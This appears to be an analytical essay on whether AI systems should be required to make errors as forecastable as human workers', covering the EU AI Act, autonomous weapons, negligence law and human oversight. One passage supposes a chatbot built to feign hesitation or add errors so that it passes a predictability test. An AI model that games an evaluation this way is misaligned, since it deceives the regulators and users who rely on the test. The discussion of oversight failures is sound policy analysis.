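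**A margin above human level** would allow for measurement error and for shared faults that people don't have. If two workers each have a true skill score of 0.34, their measured scores on 1,000 claims could easily differ by 0.1, so a margin smaller than that would add little protection. A larger margin could exclude systems that are much more accurate than people but only slightly easier to forecast. The British government objected to numerical targets for self-driving cars because small fleets produce too little crash data. That objection would also apply to forecasts of crashes, but it would be much weaker for forecasts of single actions, since researchers could watch a car meet thousands of pedestrians and ask people each time whether it will stop.

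Under **disclosure without a minimum**, companies would publish their forecast scores and customers would decide what to accept. An insurer might care most about forecasts of total claims, and a hospital about forecasts of which patients a system is likely to get wrong. The regulator would still have to choose which scores to require, or each company would publish the one that made its product look best. Disclosure would do little for bystanders, who don't choose which cars drive past them. Still, it would be a sensible start, because nobody yet has the data to set a good minimum.

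**Limits on use** would restrict an AI to cases where forecasts show it is reliable enough. *PredictaBoard* measures how large this group is. A forecasting program estimates the AI's chance of success on each case, and the AI takes only those above a cut-off that keeps its error rate within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 2%, the person in the example could take the 800 easier claims, the original model could take none, and both safer models could take all 1,000.

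This is the only one of the five designs that gives sensible results for all the workers in the table. It allows a system with predictable weaknesses to do the work it is good at, and doesn't penalise a very accurate system for having no pattern in its few errors. But someone has to do the excluded work. *PredictaBoard* describes a car that misses pedestrians only at night as safer than one that performs better overall but fails at random, because a person can take over after dark. The first car is safer only if the person does take over and the other car's random failures are common enough to matter.

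### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 14* is one of two articles in the EU's AI Act that come close to a forecastability requirement for high-risk systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", detect "unexpected performance", and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated systems.

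The article doesn't compare the system with a person, or say how to check whether overseers understand the system. A matched test could provide that check. If overseers read the instructions and still couldn't predict which cases the system would get wrong, that would be strong evidence that they didn't understand its limitations.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance over the system's lifetime. The company must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured this. The article sets no numerical minimum, and *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art, without mentioning human performance. This is close to the disclosure design, but the company discloses accuracy instead of predictability. Two systems that each make 100 errors could have the same published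 accuracy, even if one system's errors are scattered and 90 of the other's fall on cases anyone can recognise. The article also requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and measurement methods, which could include forecast scores.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

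### Advice to the US standards agency

The two Princeton submissions, from March 2026, propose thresholds for AI agents that vary by job. A chatbot that handles customers' money would need to be more consistent and safer than a research assistant used inside a company. The researchers expect agents that work alone in critical infrastructure to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. An agent that carries out 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%.

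The researchers also recommend repeating runs and rewording instructions, as Rabanser and colleagues did. They cite a New York City government chatbot that gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question. Like the Rabanser study, their submissions include no outside forecasters or human baseline. The later submission addresses NIST's draft guidance, which is voluntary.

The earlier submission uses nuclear safety to argue that a system with known kinds of failure is often preferable to one that "fails rarely but unpredictably". The safer model with evenly spread errors shows that the choice depends a great deal on how rarely the unpredictable system fails.

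### The Red Cross and autonomous weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2021) wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Once switched on, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Some armed forces already use them to shoot down missiles.

The ICRC would compare what happens when people attack targets they have chosen with what happens when they use weapons that choose the specific target. It rejects the usual comparison between people and the weapons themselves, writing that "we need not compare humans and AWS" (autonomous weapon systems). Its proposed ban sets no human baseline, so it could still prohibit a weapon that was easier to predict than a soldier.

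According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander must ensure before switching a weapon on that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and time in which it is active. Suppose one in every 1,000 vehicles a weapon attacks is civilian. A commander who gave each strike a 0.1% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle would have an almost perfect Brier score, but still wouldn't know which strike would be unlawful. The ICRC similarly doubts that a commander with only probabilities could adequately anticipate the effects of complex swarms of weapons.

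Commanders can't predict every shot their soldiers fire either. But the ICRC argues that soldiers must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful and are accountable for that judgement, and that nobody can hand this duty to a machine. Its case therefore rests partly on responsibility, and better forecasts alone would not answer it.

The ICRC proposes that weapons outside the ban attack only targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, in places without civilians, for a limited time and under human supervision. A lorry is harder to permit as a target because the same model may carry soldiers or civilians. These restrictions make the weapons easier to predict by reducing the number of situations they can encounter, without changing the software.

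These remain proposals, although the ICRC argues that existing law already prohibits weapons too unpredictable to direct at a military target. In November 2026, a conference on the UN's conventional weapons treaty did not agree to negotiate binding rules, an outcome the ICRC (2026) said it regretted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

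## The argument for the requirement, premise by premise

A regulator who can write a forecasting test still needs a good reason to impose it. The case for requiring AI to be as forecastable as the people it replaces has five premises:

1. People's errors can be forecast well enough for supervision, licensing and insurance to rest on the forecasts.
2. AI's errors on the same job are harder to forecast.
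3. At equal error rates, errors that are harder to forecast do more harm, because people catch fewer of them.
4. The human level is the right place for the bar.
5. The rule would prevent more harm than it causes by delaying safer systems.

The first three premises describe a problem and the last two defend one remedy for it, so someone could accept the first three and still prefer another remedy.

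### Premise 1: people's errors are forecastable enough

Insurers need to forecast only the total number of errors. If 1,000 claims assessors each decide 1,000 claims a year and err independently on 10% of them, an insurer can expect 100,000 errors and will usually be within 600 of the true number. Licensing works because people's abilities tend to be correlated, so an examiner can test a few and infer the rest. Supervisors need to know which kinds of case are hard. As a group, the analysts in the Halden reactor study ranked the hardest burst-tube tasks in roughly the right order.

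Forecasts of particular errors are much worse. The same analysts disagreed widely about how likely each failure was. Knowing that a worker is on a night shift hardly helps predict which cases will go wrong.

The law doesn't depend on such forecasts, though. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, cites the legal scholar Mark Grady's point that courts hold people liable for momentary lapses of attention, although nobody can avoid them all. Employers also pay for their employees' mistakes, even when they couldn't directly control how careful the employees were. An injured person can therefore get compensation for a lapse that nobody could have predicted.

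The premise that human errors are predictable is true of their total number and of the types of case in which they occur, but mostly false of individual errors. Requiring AI to match human predictability would therefore set a low bar for forecasting individual errors.

### Premise 2: AI's errors are harder to forecast

Sunayana Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that people find one another easier to understand than AI because they share a biology, many basic experiences and often a culture, and are practised at inferring what others think and intend. With AI, this skill misleads them. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that sound reasonable. People assume that common sense lies behind the fluent language, as it usually does when a person is speaking.

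Rane's examples include an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, and a test in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine and stocked it with tungsten cubes. Rane writes that no human shopkeeper would have done that. These examples show that AI can make very strange errors, but not how often it makes them or whether anyone who knew the system could have predicted them.

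Experimental evidence gives the argument some support. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) studied how people form expectations of themselves, other people and AI. Participants tended to overestimate AI's performance relative to their own. They also expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence that it wasn't.

Rane proposes that courts presume AI to be more unpredictable than people, and presume that nobody should use it for decisions that could seriously harm someone. Developers could rebut either presumption with evidence:

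- published analyses of how the system behaves, including how it is likely to fail
- independent tests on a representative sample of real uses
- data and code that outsiders can check
- a new review before anyone uses the system for a different purpose.

Rane writes mainly about general-purpose models, although one of the two worked examples is a self-driving car. The premise fits systems with narrow tasks and long records less well. The eye test IDx-DR always gives the same answer for the same image, which contradicts Rane's claim that developers can't make modern AI systems deterministic. Its misses are mostly mild cases, and nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. The German Aerospace Center's engineers have a complete list of the table entries that their collision-warning network gets wrong, and no employer has such a list for a pilot.

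A long record also has limits, because it describes only the software that produced it. Nothing in Waymo's record before August 2025 suggested that its cars would soon drive past stopped school buses.

None of the studies examined so far asked the same forecasters to predict both a person and an AI doing the same job. The premise is therefore unproven as a claim about AI as a whole, though it is a reasonable default for ordinary users of general-purpose models. A rebuttable presumption suits this evidence because it settles who has to do the testing. Developers are in the best position to do it, but Rane argues that they currently have little reason to.

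The proposal has two weaknesses. A developer could supply everything on the list without showing that anyone can use it to forecast the system's errors, so adding a matched forecasting test would be useful. Rane also expects companies to disclose dangers because disclosure could reduce their responsibility for later accidents. Reduced responsibility may be fair to a business customer who reads the report before buying, but it would be unfair to a pedestrian, who can't look up a car's test results before crossing the road.

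### Premise 3: unforeseen errors do more harm

In the claims example, a supervisor who checks the 200 hard claims catches most of the person's errors but few of the model's, although both make the same number. People who know where a system fails can also change the situation to prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which participants directed AI-controlled troops in a simulated battle. The researchers had made the AI stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could lure the enemy out of that quadrant first.

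The paper suggests that people may do better with a simple, consistent AI than with a more capable but complicated one. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues similarly argues that predictable performance may be worth a slight loss of accuracy when an AI advises a person who makes the final decision.

#### Errors that a careful user can't see

Negligence law makes people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Selbst considers a doctor whose tool suggests a rare diagnosis the doctor had missed. The tool is valuable because it finds patterns that doctors can't see, but for the same reason the doctor often has no good basis for deciding whether to believe it. The doctor may learn whether the tool was right only when the patient is harmed. If the tool recommends a treatment tailored to one patient, the doctor may never learn, because nobody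 can know how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

If it was reasonable to use an AI tool, a doctor who follows a bad recommendation that looks no different from a good one hasn't been careless, so the patient can't win a negligence claim against the doctor. AI could therefore reduce injuries and still leave more injured people without compensation. Suppose doctors injure 100 patients a year, 60 of them through carelessness, so 40 have no claim. If a tool cuts the injuries to 70, but the doctor should have noticed the error in only ten of those cases, 60 patients have no claim.

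Selbst notes that anyone would expect a diagnostic tool to cause some misdiagnoses, but the doctor can't foresee which diagnosis is wrong. Driving is different because the software does something people already understand. Anyone watching can tell that a car has hit something, although they might not have been able to stop it in time.

People can spot some of these errors. Computer scientists built a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and let doctors inspect its reasoning, and found that it rated patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients did die less often, probably because they sought help early and received emergency treatment. A doctor who saw the pattern would know not to send them home. But Selbst points out that if the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, doctors would not have known whether to trust it. Experience can also help. Staff in the Duke hospital system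 gradually got a sense of how a tool that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, behaves.

Strict liability, under which someone pays even if they were careful, would solve the compensation problem, but it would not make any error easier to predict. Selbst doubts that courts would want to impose it on users for every AI error. The eye test's maker already accepts some of this responsibility. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) note in *Humans in the Loop* that it carries medical malpractice insurance for IDx-DR because the test diagnoses patients without a doctor. But insurance pays patients after they have lost some of their sight, and the third premise is about preventing that loss.

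#### When forecasts don't help

A forecast prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports three experiments showing that telling people where an AI tends to fail can improve how well the people and the AI perform together. The benefit depended on how obvious the failures already were and on whether people could produce the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong.

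The claims example shows how much this matters. The supervisor again looks at the 200 hard claims, but may not be able to correct every error there:

| Share of errors corrected among the 200 claims | Person's errors left | Model's errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | about 80 |
| Half | 55 | about 90 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

If the supervisor can't correct anything, it makes no difference where the errors are.

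Predictable errors can be worse than scattered ones, because people can exploit them. Selbst describes research in which stickers on a stop sign made an AI read it as a yield sign, and white dots on a road made a Tesla change lanes. A fraudster who learns that an insurer's software never questions a certain kind of receipt can submit hundreds of them. A company may therefore need to show its list of the AI's weaknesses to supervisors and regulators but keep parts of it from the public.

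Concentrated errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. In the example, claimants with hard cases face a 45% chance of a wrong decision from the person and a 10% chance from the model. If nobody checks the decisions, many of those claimants would be better off with the model, even though it is less predictable.

The third premise is therefore true when someone has the time, skill and authority to correct the errors they foresee. For work that nobody reviews, a regulator would have to use the forecasts to keep the system away from cases it is expected to get wrong.

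### Premise 4: the human level is the right bar

In 2019 members of the US Congress introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Daniel Castro of the think tank ITIF objected, telling Reuters that holding algorithms to a higher standard than people implied automated decisions were "inherently less trustworthy or more dangerous than human ones", which he denied. The bill's sponsors reintroduced it in September 2025, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports it.

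In *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation*, Castro (2023) argues that whatever is legal for a person should generally be legal for an AI system. He considers it a penalty to hold AI to higher standards or to place extra obligations on firms before they can use it.

A rule that AI be as predictable as a person doesn't literally set a higher standard. It does put the burden of proof on AI alone, because nobody measures how well colleagues can predict a new claims assessor's mistakes before hiring them. But Castro also wants regulators to set rules for performance instead of process. For example, he would make lenders prove that their credit models assess risk accurately for every protected group, without telling them what training data to use. A forecasting test would be a rule of this kind, and an insurer could apply it to any claims process, whether people or AI make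 the decisions.

#### Scale and delay

A common reply to the charge of a double standard is that software operates at a much larger scale than any employee. But scale alone doesn't always mean more victims. Suppose a person and a program each have a hidden fault that makes them wrongly refuse 1% of claims, one victim in ten complains, and an investigation begins after 20 complaints. Each will have wrongly refused about 200 claims by then. A person who decides 1,000 claims a year would take 20 years to reach that number, and a program that decides a million would take about a week.

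Scale is dangerous because errors are corrected only after a delay. If complaints arrive three months late, the person wrongly refuses two or three more claims in that time, while the program wrongly refuses about 2,500. If all the failures happen within hours, as in the San Francisco power cut, the investigation can only prevent a recurrence.

This reply justifies treating software differently, but it doesn't justify setting the requirement at the human level. Human workers don't all fail at once because of one update, so a regulator can't use their record to decide how much shared failure is acceptable. A regulator worried about it would set a separate limit on it or require a margin above the human level.

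#### The reasonable person

Courts already compare conduct with human behaviour in negligence cases, but they ask what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation instead of measuring how any real group performs. Rane quotes a 1931 treatise by the legal scholar Fowler Harper, who wrote that the "ordinary reasonable man" knows from general experience and common sense which harms are probable.

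Applying this standard to AI would mean asking whether a reasonable person would have driven past the school bus or ordered the tungsten cubes. The standard requires no baseline data, and it covers bizarre acts no matter how rare they are. Selbst notes that the law holds even inept people to it, so a company couldn't excuse a crash by showing that its software couldn't have done better.

But courts apply the reasonable-person standard after the harm, too late to help a supervisor decide which cases to check. The standard could also count against good decisions that no person would make. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that one expert took for a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. A reasonable doctor might likewise reject a correct diagnosis. The standard is therefore more useful for deciding who pays for harm than for deciding which systems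 to approve.

#### Work that no person does, and skills that people lose

Some AI systems have no human predecessor. Security software learns what normal traffic on a computer network looks like and reports anything unusual. Selbst thinks people could hardly attempt this without computers. Trading programs act within millionths of a second. Crootof and colleagues report that users were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute in early 2020. Watching all of it once would have taken 90,000 people working eight hours a day. For such work, a regulator could compare a new system with the software it replaces, or set a fixed threshold as the FDA did for IDx-DR.

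Where a human baseline exists, AI can change it. Crootof and colleagues describe "skill fade", the loss of ability in people who rely on automation. Suppose assessors err on 10% of claims before their office adopts AI and on 15% five years later, because they have had less practice. An AI with a 12% error rate would fall short of the human baseline at first and beat it five years later without having improved. The bar for predictability could fall too, if people who have lost practice start making mistakes on easy claims as well as hard ones.

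A regulator could prevent this by measuring people before AI becomes common in a job and keeping the result as the baseline. That baseline would go out of date as the work changed, but it would at least not reward a company for its customers' loss of skill. The human level is only a convenient starting point for jobs that people still do well.

### Premise 5: the rule prevents more harm than it causes

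Castro complains that policymakers often ignore the benefits that a rule delays. If Waymo's reported injury-crash rates are right, for example, replacing 100 million miles of its driving with average human driving would cause about 310 more injury crashes. To be justified, a rule that blocked that driving would have to prevent at least as much harm in some other way.

The value of the requirement depends heavily on how long it delays approval. Suppose ten systems are awaiting approval. Nine would each prevent 300 injuries a year, and the tenth has a hidden fault that a forecasting test would reveal. If the test delays all ten for a year, 2,700 preventable injuries occur, so the rule is worthwhile only if the fault would have caused more than that. If the test takes three months, the figure falls to 675. Letting the nine work under supervision or in a limited area during the test would reduce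 it further.

Supporters of the rule can reply that a single shared fault might injure thousands. That is a good argument for testing systems that control cars or medicines in large numbers, but not for testing a program that sorts a small firm's invoices, where the worst outcome is a few late payments.

#### A system that fails often but predictably

The rule could also approve the wrong systems, because a skill score can favour a model whose errors are frequent but easy to foresee. For example, a claims model might get all 200 hard claims wrong and all 800 others right. A rule based on that score would approve it and reject a safer model that made ten scattered errors.

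The first model is useful if staff take over the 200 hard claims, because it then saves them 800 decisions and makes no errors of its own. But if the office is busy and lets it decide everything, 200 people get a wrong decision instead of ten. The rule would therefore also need to limit total errors and keep the system from handling cases it is known to get wrong.

#### Systems made to look human

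Developers might also try to pass the test by making a system seem human. A chatbot could hesitate over questions that people find hard, even when it can answer them correctly, and reply confidently to easy ones, even when it is wrong. Users might well find it more predictable, but this would improve its score only if the test measured their impressions rather than the accuracy of their forecasts.

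People's opinions of AI also don't always match their behaviour. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, errors on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones did, but participants' bids to use the tool did not differ significantly between the two cases.

A developer could go further and train a system to fail on the same cases as people do. This would make the forecasts more accurate, but the public would be worse off if the developer did it by adding errors on hard cases. Anthis and colleagues suggest a distinction between systems that match what people already expect and systems whose abilities people come to see clearly, through experience or because the pattern is easy to notice. This distinction would help a regulator avoid rewarding added errors. If the regulator gives forecasters time to learn a system's record, it rewards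 clear understanding, and the developer has less reason to imitate people.

Nobody has the data to settle the fifth premise in general. It is most plausible when the test is short, comes with a limit on errors, and applies to a widely used system that could cause serious harm. It is least plausible when the test keeps a much safer system out of use until its few remaining errors form a pattern.

### Whether human oversight can replace forecastability

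A less demanding remedy would be to accept that AI systems are hard to predict and have a person watch them. More than 40 government policies in the United States already require people to oversee algorithms or take part in their decisions, according to research that Crootof and colleagues cite.

"Humans in the Loop" argues that policymakers often fall into what it calls the "MABA-MABA trap", expecting a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", which go back to a 1951 report on air traffic control. People cope better with unusual situations and machines are more consistent, but combining them can also join human slowness to a machine's rigidity. People tend to trust automated advice too much, their attention wanders when little happens, and they lose the skills they need to take over.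 They may also be supervising a system that an employer bought because it outperforms them.

Such a combination failed in 2017, when the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had been making errors, so the captain switched it to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let sailors at different stations transfer the steering without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

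The captain was there to take over from the machine, but he couldn't predict what it would do when he took over. Oversight meant to correct errors depends on this kind of predictability, because an overseer has to know when to step in. If nothing distinguishes bad decisions from good ones, the only safe method is to redo them all. Selbst also describes the opposite problem. Software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations often raises so many alarms that doctors start ignoring them.

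Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for involving a person, and most have little to do with catching mistakes. A person may be there to explain a decision, to treat the people it affects with dignity, to slow the process down or to preserve a job. Another reason is to have someone to blame. If the law holds the person on the spot liable, a company gains from putting somebody there, even somebody with no real power to change the outcome. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with criminal negligence. But courts don't always accept that the person was at fault. Rane describes a fatal crash in which Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and intervened, and the jury still found against the company.

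Oversight can make up for poor forecasts when the overseer has time to judge each decision independently and can reverse it before it does harm. In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, the doctor's review protects patients even if nobody can predict which renewals the AI will get wrong, as long as the doctor has enough information to notice the errors. But reviewing the AI's work saves the doctor much less time than letting it work alone. A passenger in a self-driving car doesn't have time to intervene, and often has no way to do so.

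Crootof and colleagues recommend that policymakers regulate the person and the machine as one system, and first decide what they want the person to do. If the job is to catch errors, a regulator could plant known errors in the work and count how many the person corrects. The test would need a realistic workload and long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, because people stop paying attention under those conditions.
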